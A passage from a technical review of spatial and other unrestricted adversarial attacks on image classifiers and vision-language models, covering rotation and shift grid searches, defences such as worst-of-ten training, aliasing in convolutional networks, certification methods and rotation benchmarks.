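For example, rotating the picture by 30° and then shifting it 3 pixels horizontally moves the pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.7, 5). Such positions fall between the pixels of the new picture, so the program calculates each new pixel value as a weighted average of the nearest original ones (bilinear interpolation). Any part of the frame that the moved picture no longer covers becomes black.

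Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30° either way and shifts to about 10% of the image size, so that the pictures would still look similar to the originals. This allows shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and up to 24 pixels on ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) suggests choosing the range more systematically, by measuring how quickly people label rotated pictures and allowing only the angles at which their reaction time stays roughly constant.

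Within the range, the attacker wants the setting that raises the model's loss L the most:

max over δu, δv, θ of L(x′, y),

where x′ is the transformed picture and y its true label. Engstrom and colleagues tried three ways of searching for it.

The gradient attack applies projected gradient descent to the rotation angle and the two shifts instead of the pixels. The transformation is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how the loss changes with each of these three values. The attack starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps, with a step size of 1% of the allowed range.

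The grid search attack uses five equally spaced values for each of the horizontal and vertical shifts and 31 for the angle, so it tries 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings on every image. On CIFAR-10, the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are 2° apart. The attack succeeds if the classifier gets the image wrong at any setting. Nobody could search pixel changes this way, because even two options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² combinations.

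The worst-of-k attack draws k rotation and translation settings at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 1 it is a single random transformation, and as k grows it approaches a full search. The random and grid attacks are black-box attacks, while the gradient attack needs access to the model's internals.

### What the attacks did to ordinary classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST and two residual networks (a standard design for image classifiers), one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The table gives each model's accuracy after ordinary training.

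| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A single random transformation lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that such models may be unreliable even without an attacker. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real pictures are tilted by up to 30°, which the experiment did not measure.

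Ten random tries per picture reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20%. Ten is a very small number of submissions for a black-box attack, where keeping that number down is usually the main difficulty. If every picture had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly after any one transformation, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly after all ten. Some pictures must therefore withstand most settings, while others fail at many. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by counting the harmful grid settings for each picture. Most pictures had only a few, which only an exhaustive search reliably finds, but a significant minority failed at 20% or more of the settings.

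Rotations and shifts also cause more errors together than separately. On MNIST, the classifier got 90% of digits right when the attacker used only shifts and 71% when the attacker used only rotations, but just 26% when the attacker could use any combination on the grid. At least a third of all the digits were therefore misclassified only when the attacker combined a shift with a rotation.

Ordinary training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet crops each picture at random, which gives some protection against shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues left out the random crops, accuracy under the full grid search fell from 31% to 17% on ImageNet and from 2.8% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10. Networks adversarially trained against L-infinity noise, rather than against rotations and translations, also failed the grid search. All of these networks date from 2017 or earlier, but newer designs are still vulnerable. *Alias-Free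 ViT* (2025) reports that ordinary vision transformers lose 14% to 25% of their accuracy to the worst shift of up to six pixels.

### Why following the gradient fails

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack reduced accuracy to 63%, slightly less than the reduction to 61% from one random transformation. Since the attack starts from a random setting, its 200 steps did not make it more effective overall. The result on ImageNet was similar. On MNIST the steps helped, but accuracy was still 80%, while the grid search reduced it to 26%.

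To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues took a few random images from each dataset and plotted the loss as they varied the angle and a shift. The plots had many peaks, a lot of them low. The gradient attack can therefore stop at a low peak, where the model still classifies the image correctly, even though rotating the image a few more degrees one way or the other would fool it. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker no useful direction.

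Pixel attacks also face many peaks in the loss, but Mądry and colleagues found that nearly all of these were about equally high, so it hardly mattered which one PGD reached. The choice of peak matters a great deal for rotations and shifts, and Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having so few parameters makes the peaks a more serious obstacle. This is plausible, because a pixel attack that can't make progress by changing one value has thousands of others to try, while a spatial attack has only two others.

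The rotation angles at which a classifier mislabels a given ImageNet image often fall in several separate ranges. The classifier can mislabel the image at one angle, label it correctly at a slightly larger one, and mislabel it again beyond that. Testing only the largest permitted rotation would therefore miss many failures.

Testing a model with only the gradient attack can make it look much safer than it is. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on transformations found by gradient steps. The network had 90% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 70% under the grid search.

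### Ruling out missing corners and black edges

Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners, and shifting it cuts off a strip along one side. A classifier might fail simply because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border around every picture, so that nothing left the frame during the transformation, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures.

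The grid search also lowered these networks' accuracy, from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet. Shifts alone, which don't tilt the picture, cut the ImageNet network's accuracy to 28%. Because a shift inside a black border removes nothing from the picture, missing content can't explain these errors.

The bordered ImageNet network did even worse than the original, which kept 31% accuracy. But the two networks were trained on different pictures, so the comparison does not show that cropping makes a picture easier to classify.

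The black areas are another possible cause, since ordinary photographs don't have black wedges at the edges. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture instead. The standard network failed either way, with an accuracy under the grid search of 5% with mirrored edges and 8% with black ones.

### Three defences

The simplest defence is random augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift from the attacker's range to each training picture. A second defence, worst-of-ten training, is a form of adversarial training. It draws ten random transformations for each picture and trains the model on the one with the highest loss. A full grid search at every training step would find transformations with higher loss, but it would make training take hundreds of times longer.

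Voting is a defense applied after training. The classifier makes several copies of the input picture, rotates each by a random angle of up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of the image size, and returns the label it gives most often. If only a few combinations of rotation and shift fool the model on a given picture, it should classify most of the copies correctly.

The table shows accuracy under the full grid for models trained on rotations of up to 30°. The last column gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images.

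| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 76.0% |
| Voting only | 18.8% | 7.9% | 40.2% | 73.2% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% | 66.0% |
| Random augmentation and voting | 95.3% | 69.7% | 44.5% | 72.4% |
| Worst-of-ten training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% | 76.1% |
| Worst-of-ten training and voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% | 74.9% |

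Random augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST but hardly helps on ImageNet, where it raises accuracy under attack by less than two points and lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten. Augmentation trains the model to do well on a typical transformation, while the attacker looks for the worst one. On CIFAR-10, the augmented model classified 91% of randomly transformed pictures correctly but only 59% under the grid search.

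Worst-of-ten training comes closer to what the attacker does, and it raised ImageNet accuracy under attack to 53% without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training because, for each picture, the program runs the model forwards ten times to find the worst transformation and backwards once to update the model. Ordinary training runs it once each way.

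Voting needs no new training, but it multiplies the time to classify a picture by the number of copies. It also requires a model that already copes with rotated pictures, because if the attacker has turned a picture by 30°, some of the copies may be turned by as much as 45°. Voting lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 80%, and it made the ordinary MNIST network less accurate under attack. It worked much better after worst-of-ten training, and together the two defences reached 56% on ImageNet. When the training range was widened to rotations of up to 40°, the combination reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST.

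Some of this robustness depends on how the program fills the areas that a rotation or translation leaves empty. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations with black edges had 60% accuracy under a grid search that also used black edges, but 41% when the attacker used mirrored ones. After training on both kinds of edge, accuracy was 57% with black edges and 53% with mirrored ones. A defence tested with only one kind of edge may therefore look more general than it is.

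### Penalising changes in the output

Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-ten training by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between the model's outputs on the original picture and on a transformed copy. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the grid search from 71% to 77%, compared with 10% for their ordinary network. They reached 79% by using gradient steps to find the transformed copies.

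The gradient attack is a weak test but useful in training. With norm-bounded attacks, networks trained on the one-step FGSM attack could still fail completely against PGD. With rotations and translations, training on a weak attack produced a network that withstood a much stronger one fairly well, at least when Yang and colleagues combined this training with the penalty.

They also compared these networks with ones that have some built-in invariance. One network had filters that respond in a matching way when a picture turns by 90°. After ordinary training, it had only 17% accuracy under the CIFAR-10 grid search. Adding random rotations to its training raised this to 72%, still below the best ordinary network with the penalty. Handling quarter turns exactly does not guarantee that a network can handle the small angles the attacker uses.

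Norm-bounded robustness usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered pictures, but Yang and colleagues argue that spatial robustness need not. They assume that every picture belongs to exactly one set of rotated and shifted versions, and that the probability of each label is the same for every version in a set. They prove that, under these assumptions and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. Giving the same answer for the whole set does not increase the ordinary loss, because the differences between versions carry no information about the label. The regions within a norm bound do not divide pictures into separate sets, because the regions around two nearby pictures overlap.

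The attacker's range doesn't quite satisfy the assumption either. A program can rotate a picture that has already been rotated by 30°, so the ranges around different versions overlap, and enough small rotations turn a 6 into a 9. The experiments only partly fit the theorem. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers whose digits naturally vary in angle, training with the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 19% to 93% and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.1% to 90.4%, a small loss compared with the gain under attack.

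### How close the grid comes to the true worst case

A grid search tests a finite set of angles and shifts, but an attacker may choose any within the range. A classifier that labels a picture correctly at rotations of 6° and 8° could still misclassify it at 7°. Accuracy under the grid search is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. The gaps between tested shifts are especially wide on ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts in the grid used by Engstrom and colleagues are 12 pixels apart.

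A finer search seems to find few extra failures. When Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 7,500 combinations of rotation and translation instead of 775, accuracy fell only slightly.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed grid with a search that concentrates on the settings most likely to fool the classifier. Their program, GeoRobust, treats the whole range of settings as a box and measures how far the correct class leads the others at the centre. It divides the box into thirds along each dimension, measures the lead at the new centres, and keeps dividing the boxes where the lead is small or where it has tested few points. Because it eventually divides every box, the search can get as close as desired to the worst setting, provided there is a limit to how fast the model's scores change.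 The search time grows quickly with the number of transformation parameters.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes of scale of up to 10%. GeoRobust and a grid search that used a lot of computation both cut a network's accuracy from 74% to 46%, while trying random settings cut it to 49%. The matching results suggest that a fine enough grid misses little, although both methods may have missed a harmful setting.

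GeoRobust also estimates how much lower the true accuracy might be. It takes the steepest change in the lead between any two neighbouring points it has tested, and assumes that the lead never falls faster than that between tested points. For one network with 78% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, the attack reduced accuracy to 54%, but GeoRobust verified only 31% of the pictures as safe. The verified figure is also an estimate, because the lead might fall faster somewhere GeoRobust has not tested.

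A proof removes this uncertainty. *TSS* (2020) extends randomized smoothing from pixel noise to transformations such as rotation, and certifies robustness on ImageNet as well as on smaller images. For a CIFAR-10 model smoothed this way, Wang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63.6% and an accuracy under attack of 69.4% for rotations of up to 30°, so the model's true accuracy against worst-case rotations lies between the two.

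## Why do shifts and rotations change a model's answer, and do newer models still fail?

Engineers chose convolutional networks for images partly because the design was supposed to recognize an object wherever it appeared in the image. In the 1980s, Fukushima wrote that the final response of the neocognitron, a forerunner of these networks, was not affected at all by a shift in a pattern's position. Modern networks use the same basic operation, yet shifting a photograph by one pixel can change their answer.

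### How subsampling breaks shift-invariance

A convolution slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, over the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, in which a high value means that a certain pattern, such as a vertical edge, is present at that position. If the picture moves three pixels to the right, so does everything in the feature map. This property is shift-equivariance:

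F(shift(x)) = shift(F(x)).

A classifier needs shift-invariance, F(shift(x)) = F(x), because moving a panda within the frame doesn't change what it is. Adding up each feature map over all positions is an extra step that seems to provide this, since the total is the same wherever the high values are. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network with only these steps would be fully invariant, even for patterns unlike anything in its training data.

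Real networks also subsample, which means that they keep only some positions of a feature map, usually every second one in each direction. This saves computation but breaks the proof. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows how with a row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max-pooling, a common way to subsample, divides the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into pairs and keeps the larger value of each, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place and the first value moves to the end, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. A shift of one place has changed half of the output values from 0 to 1.

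Max-pooling combines two operations, and only one of them does the damage. It takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, which turns the original row into

0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

This operation is shift-equivariant. Max-pooling then keeps every second value, which in the original row means the first, third, fifth and seventh. After the shift, it keeps the values that were second, fourth, sixth and eighth.

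Zhang therefore blurs the row between the two operations. One of his filters replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The row becomes

0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75,

and keeping every second value gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. No value now differs by more than 0.25 between the two versions. Both also add up to 3, whereas the totals without blurring were 2 and 4, so a network that sums its feature maps would get the same result for both.

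In signal processing, this problem is called aliasing. It also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards. According to the sampling theorem, samples fully capture a signal only if they come at least twice as often as its fastest oscillation. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a detector that responds only when part of an object is exactly at the centre of its field. After subsampling by two, the response remains in the feature map only if the part is on an even pixel. A detector that responds over a wider area produces a smoother feature map, which can survive the subsampling.

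Deep networks subsample several times. After a network halves its feature maps once, exact invariance holds only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and after a second halving, only for shifts by multiples of four. One CIFAR-10 network that Zhang examined halves its feature maps five times, so the shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels, the full width of the image. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet network, at 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

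### What blurring achieves

To test the remedy, Zhang measured how often a network gives the same answer to two differently shifted copies of a picture. On ImageNet, blurring raised this consistency for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, by 0.8, 1.7 or 2.1 percentage points, with the largest gain from the strongest blur. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points with blurring, even though blurring discards detail.

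The gains in consistency are modest, partly because a short filter weakens fast oscillations without removing them, and later steps, such as replacing negative values with zero, create new ones. Zhang also left the first subsampling convolution in ResNet-50 unblurred, because computing it at full resolution would take too long. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that this kind of blurring reduces aliasing but does not give exact equivariance in theory. Its method instead removes every frequency that the coarser grid cannot represent.

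*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes another solution, which doesn't use blurring. The network chooses which positions to keep based on their values. In Zhang's example, the choice is between 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. If the network always keeps the set with the larger values, it picks 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift, so the output doesn't change.

This invariance is exact for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the frame on one side reappear on the other. An ordinary shift removes a strip of the picture and adds a new one, so the network receives different information. Researchers often test with circular shifts so that any change in the output must come from the network. An attacker isn't limited to circular shifts, and can also shift a picture by half a pixel, which changes the pixel values through interpolation.

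### How often one pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss measured how common the problem is in six ready-trained networks from two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and made two versions of each that differed by one pixel, in four different ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
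- They did the same but filled the background with colours that continued the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

People could not see the difference between the two versions. The table shows how often this difference changed the network's answer for the two methods that Azulay and Weiss compared across both libraries.

| Network | Moved crop | Small photograph moved on black |
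|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

These rates are high for a change that was not chosen to fool the network. Engstrom and colleagues searched hundreds of settings for each picture, while Azulay and Weiss applied one fixed change and counted how often the answer changed. A changed answer is not always a new mistake, because the original answer may have been wrong and the new one may be right.

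Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers to see where the invariance disappears. A one-pixel shift changed the answers of classifiers based on early layers less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This fits the aliasing explanation, because deeper layers come after more subsampling.

### Photographers centre their subjects

Because of aliasing, a network's design does not guarantee invariance, but the network might still learn it from examples. Azulay and Weiss argue that standard training isn't enough to teach it, because the photographs are biased. Photographers usually put their subject near the centre and hold the camera level, so few training pictures show a small panda in a corner or on a steep slant. Standard training crops each photograph at random, which gives the network the same object at many positions and sizes, but only around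 the photographer's typical view.

They argue that networks learn to be invariant only for pictures that closely resemble typical training pictures. They compare this with a support vector machine trained on shifted copies of its examples, which gives the same answer to every shifted copy of a training pattern but not necessarily to shifted copies of a new pattern.

The results in the table fit this account. The crops resemble training pictures, and four of the five networks changed their answer on only 5% to 7% of them. All five changed it roughly two or three times as often on the small photographs, which look unlike most of the training data. Azulay and Weiss argue that the small photographs are still a fair test, because a fully invariant network's invariance would not depend on what the picture shows. They conclude that more varied training data solves the problem only partly, as blurring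 does.

Subsampling and biased data also cause problems with rotations. When a picture turns slightly, each small region moves by its own short distance, so the sampling problem appears in every region. Ordinary convolutions are also not equivariant to rotation, even without subsampling. A filter for vertical edges responds less as the edge tilts, so the network must learn separate filters for other angles.

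### Networks with built-in rotation symmetry

A group-equivariant network extends to rotations what convolution does for shifts. In the mathematical sense, a group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the four quarter turns. The simplest version of the network applies each filter in four orientations, 90° apart. When the picture makes a quarter turn, the four feature maps turn with it and swap places, but their values stay the same. Adding up over all orientations and positions then gives

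f(g·x) = f(x)

for every picture x and every quarter turn g. The equation holds whatever weights the network has learned, so it does not depend on having rotated pictures in the training data.

Quarter turns move every pixel of a square picture exactly onto another pixel. At other angles, interpolation removes some fine detail, so the rotated picture is no longer an exact copy. Two turns of 45° therefore give a blurrier picture than a single turn of 90°. Even a network with filters for many angles can only be approximately invariant at angles between quarter turns. Cut-off corners and filled-in edges cause further errors.

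Subsampling can break the guarantee even for exact turns. Suppose a layer keeps columns 1, 3, 5 and 7 of a feature map with eight columns. A half turn moves their contents to columns 8, 6, 4 and 2, all of which the layer discards. The designer has to choose feature map sizes and sampling positions so that a turn maps the kept positions onto one another. These limits help explain why the equivariant network that Yang and colleagues tested did so poorly under the grid search after ordinary training.

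Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, accept that equivariant networks have a sound mathematical basis, but consider them too rigid and think they require too much computation. They instead straighten the picture before classifying it. A small extra network estimates how far the picture has turned, shifted or changed in size, and the program reverses the change. Earlier networks of this type could go wrong in training, for example by squashing the whole picture into a line, so Schmidt and colleagues keep each estimate within a fixed range. This method lacks the mathematical guarantee of an equivariant network, and if the extra network estimates the angle wrongly, the classifier receives a picture that is still tilted.

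### Proving that no angle in a range works

It is easy to prove whether a model's answer stays the same under small whole-pixel shifts, because a program can test every one. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 cases. Rotations are harder because testing a grid of angles leaves the angles in between untested.

Balunović and colleagues (2019) cover every rotation angle in a range by calculating limits on the pixel values. They divide the range into short intervals and, for each pixel, find a lower and an upper limit that hold at every angle in the interval. A verifier then calculates, layer by layer, how low or high each class score can get when the pixels stay within these limits. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no angle in the interval can change the answer. The limits get looser with every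 layer, which makes the method hard to apply to large networks.

TSS uses randomized smoothing instead of following the limits through the network. Smoothing guarantees the same answer for all pixel changes within an L2 radius. TSS first rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles and certifies a radius at each one. It then calculates the largest possible L2 distance between the picture at any angle in between and its version at the nearest tested angle. If this distance is never more than 0.3 and every certified radius is at least 0.4, every rotated picture in the range lies inside a certified region. The proof is complete if all these regions have the same label.

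A norm-bounded guarantee can thus cover rotations of up to 30°, even though a 30° rotation is far outside any usual norm budget, because the program needs the norm only for the tiny rotation between one tested angle and the next. Wang and colleagues used a model of this kind and reported a certified accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 30°. The guarantee covers only the transformation described in the proof, including how it interpolates pixels and handles the image's edges.

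### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many systems, first cut the picture into non-overlapping square patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and then compares the patches with one another. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from every patch into the next one, which can change every patch's list of numbers. Cutting the image into patches also subsamples it by a factor of 16 or 32 in a single step. One might therefore expect transformers to do worse than convolutional networks under a spatial attack, especially with larger patches.

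Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* with a grid search on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they tried all 2,511 combinations of 31 rotations of up to 30° with 9 horizontal and 9 vertical shifts of up to 16 pixels. The shifts were 4 pixels apart, a finer grid than Engstrom and colleagues used on ImageNet.

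Transformers and ResNets were both vulnerable to shifts and rotations. Bhojanapalli and colleagues were surprised that transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of similar size. Transformers with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets. This supports the idea that coarse sampling hurts robustness, but patch size may not be the only cause. Models with larger patches also do less computation per image, and the study found that smaller patches could also improve robustness to noise, blur and bad weather.

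ResNets and transformers with 16-pixel patches had similar results, so convolution gives little practical protection against this attack. *Alias-Free ViT* showed that later transformers are still vulnerable even to small shifts without rotation.

### Recognising a rotated object and naming its angle

Many vision-language models process images with a vision transformer. Researchers have tested how these models handle rotation in two ways. One test rotates a picture of a dog and asks what it shows, and the other asks how far the picture has been rotated. Only the first test measures spatial robustness. A model whose internal description of the dog was the same at every angle would be perfectly robust to rotation, but it could not name the angle because the description would contain no information about it.

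In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models which of the four angles they had used. GPT-4o was right for 99% of the upright photographs and 93% of the upside-down ones, but for 69% at 90° and only 19% at 270°. Its average on the sideways photographs was 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing between 90° and 270°. None of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably tell these two angles apart.

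Extra training did not help with the sideways photographs. During training, accuracy at 90° and accuracy at 270° moved in opposite directions. Human evaluators averaged above 97% at every angle on a set of 50 photographs, but that figure is slightly inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded photographs that at least two of the three evaluators got wrong.

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) compared how well models recognize objects with how well they detect rotation. They showed six models pairs of pictures and asked either which of seven objects the pictures contained or whether the second picture was a rotated copy of the first. The rotations were 90°, 180° and 270°. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models. Guessing would score 50% on the rotation question.

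| Model | Photographs: object | Photographs: rotation | Sketches: object | Sketches: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.7% | 96.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 64.6% | 96.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 92.3% |

The perfect scores on photographs are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because each pair included the original, unrotated picture, and a model could name the object from that picture alone. The test also had only seven possible answers, which made it much easier than choosing among ImageNet's thousand classes.

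Some of the open Qwen models' errors on rotation may come from how they handle the question, because they tended to answer "no" whether or not the second picture was a rotated copy. GPT-5.2 accepted only 34% of correctly rotated pairs of characters from the Malayalam script. After Qiu and colleagues added two labelled examples to the instructions, it accepted 85%, and its accuracy on pairs that did not match fell by only about two points. The models therefore seem better at comparing shapes than their answers without examples suggest, though still unreliable.

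### Everyday alterations and the missing worst-case test

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) comes closer to testing spatial robustness because it keeps the question the same and alters only the picture. It uses 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths. The main comparison covers nine of the 11 open models tested, all with multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the picture, flipping the picture top to bottom lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, and flipping it left to right lowered it by 6.9 points.

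Some of these errors may occur because the alteration changes the correct answer. Mirroring an image left to right reverses any writing and swaps left and right, so it can change the correct answer to a question about either. Ordinary rotation has less of this problem, and it did less harm. Even at the greatest strength tested, it was not among the five most damaging alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench.

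Strong resampling, which recalculates the picture on a different pixel grid, lowered accuracy the most, by 26 to 34 points. Strong JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point on average. Saxena and colleagues suspect that resampling and warping disturb the contents of the patches in ways the vision transformer did not encounter in training. That would fit the results on patch size, but they did not test the explanation directly.

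None of these three studies of vision-language models searches for the most harmful angle or shift for each picture. Saxena and colleagues apply each alteration once at each strength. This is closer to the single random transformation of Engstrom and colleagues than to their grid search, which was far more damaging. Good results on fixed alterations are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in the worst case. A 775-point grid over the 869 MMBench questions in the study would take about 673,000 calls per model, which is feasible for a small open model but expensive for a commercial one that charges per call.

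## What other changes fool a classifier without obeying a pixel limit?

A spatial attack shifts or rotates the whole image without distorting it. An attacker can also warp the image, change its colors, show the object from another angle, or generate a new image. No pixel norm limits these changes, so each attack relies on some other method to preserve the true label, and no method in use guarantees this.

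### Bending the picture

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move by its own distance. A flow field gives each pixel p of the new image a horizontal displacement Δu and a vertical displacement Δv. The program looks up the displaced position in the original picture and copies the value it finds there, interpolating between pixels where necessary. The attacker then uses gradients to choose the displacements that minimise

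L_adv + τ·L_flow.

L_adv is low when the classifier returns the wrong label. In a targeted attack, it is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class. L_flow is the smoothness penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring displacements:

L_flow = Σ over neighbouring pixels p, q of √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ).

Two neighbouring pixels that both move two pixels to the right add zero to the penalty, but if one of them moves only one pixel, they add 1. The penalty therefore depends only on how unevenly neighbouring pixels move, so shifting the whole picture adds nothing to it. The constant τ sets the weight of smoothness relative to fooling the classifier.

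The attack assumes that a smoothly bent picture of a panda still shows a panda. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a study by Xiao and colleagues in which people found the bent pictures more similar to the originals than pictures attacked with FGSM or another norm-bounded method. But the bending is less smooth than the penalty suggests. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the value of τ, the attack mostly swaps pixels within a few small regions and barely changes the overall shape of objects.

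Other attacks also use flow fields. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) looks for a single field that fools the classifier on many images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) displaces only the colour and leaves every pixel's brightness unchanged.

### Changing colours and textures

People can recognise most objects in a black-and-white photograph. Colour attacks exploit this by changing an image's colours while keeping its pattern of light and dark. The simplest, by Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), shifts each pixel's hue and saturation but not its brightness. A car could be any colour, so recolouring it doesn't change the correct label, but an orange that turns yellow may start to look like a lemon, which is a separate ImageNet class.

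Later attacks choose the colours more carefully. Natural Color Fool (2022) divides a picture into regions and recolours each with colours that such regions have in real scenes. The cAdv attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that colours in grey photographs from a few colour hints. It adjusts the hints until the classifier makes a mistake, and relies on the network to keep the result plausible. The paper's second attack, tAdv, adds the texture of another image while keeping the layout of the original.

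Both attacks work very well against a model whose gradients the attacker can compute, but their images often fail to fool other models. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both attacks to make images against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 misclassified 97.2% of the cAdv images and 99.0% of the tAdv images, while nine other networks misclassified only 32.0% and 26.0% on average. These rates include the images that the networks already misclassified before the attack, about 7% of the total.

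### Turning the object in three dimensions

Rotating a photograph of a school bus turns the bus within the plane of the picture. An attacker with a three-dimensional model of the bus can also use a graphics program to show it from below, from behind or lying on its roof. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) varied six numbers, three for the object's rotation and three for its position relative to the camera, to search for poses that made a classifier fail.

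Poses that fool the classifier are so common that an attacker hardly needs to search for them. Alcorn and colleagues chose objects that the classifier recognised easily in their usual poses, and found that it misclassified them in 97% of all possible poses. Other networks trained on ImageNet misclassified almost all of the same pictures. The high error rate fits Azulay and Weiss's argument about photographers, since few people photograph a bus from underneath.

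The graphics program always draws the same bus, so the object's identity is certain, but a person who sees only the picture may not recognise it. From directly below, a bus is a rectangle with wheels and pipes. The 97% figure therefore shows that the classifier has learned only a narrow range of views, but it overstates the number of adversarial examples if people would also fail to recognise some of the objects.

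### Searching an image generator

The attacks described so far start from an existing picture or object. Song and colleagues instead generate the whole image. They first train a generator g, a network that takes a list of random numbers z and a class y and returns a picture of that class. The list z, called the latent code, determines details such as how thick or slanted a handwritten digit is. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to make this difficult.

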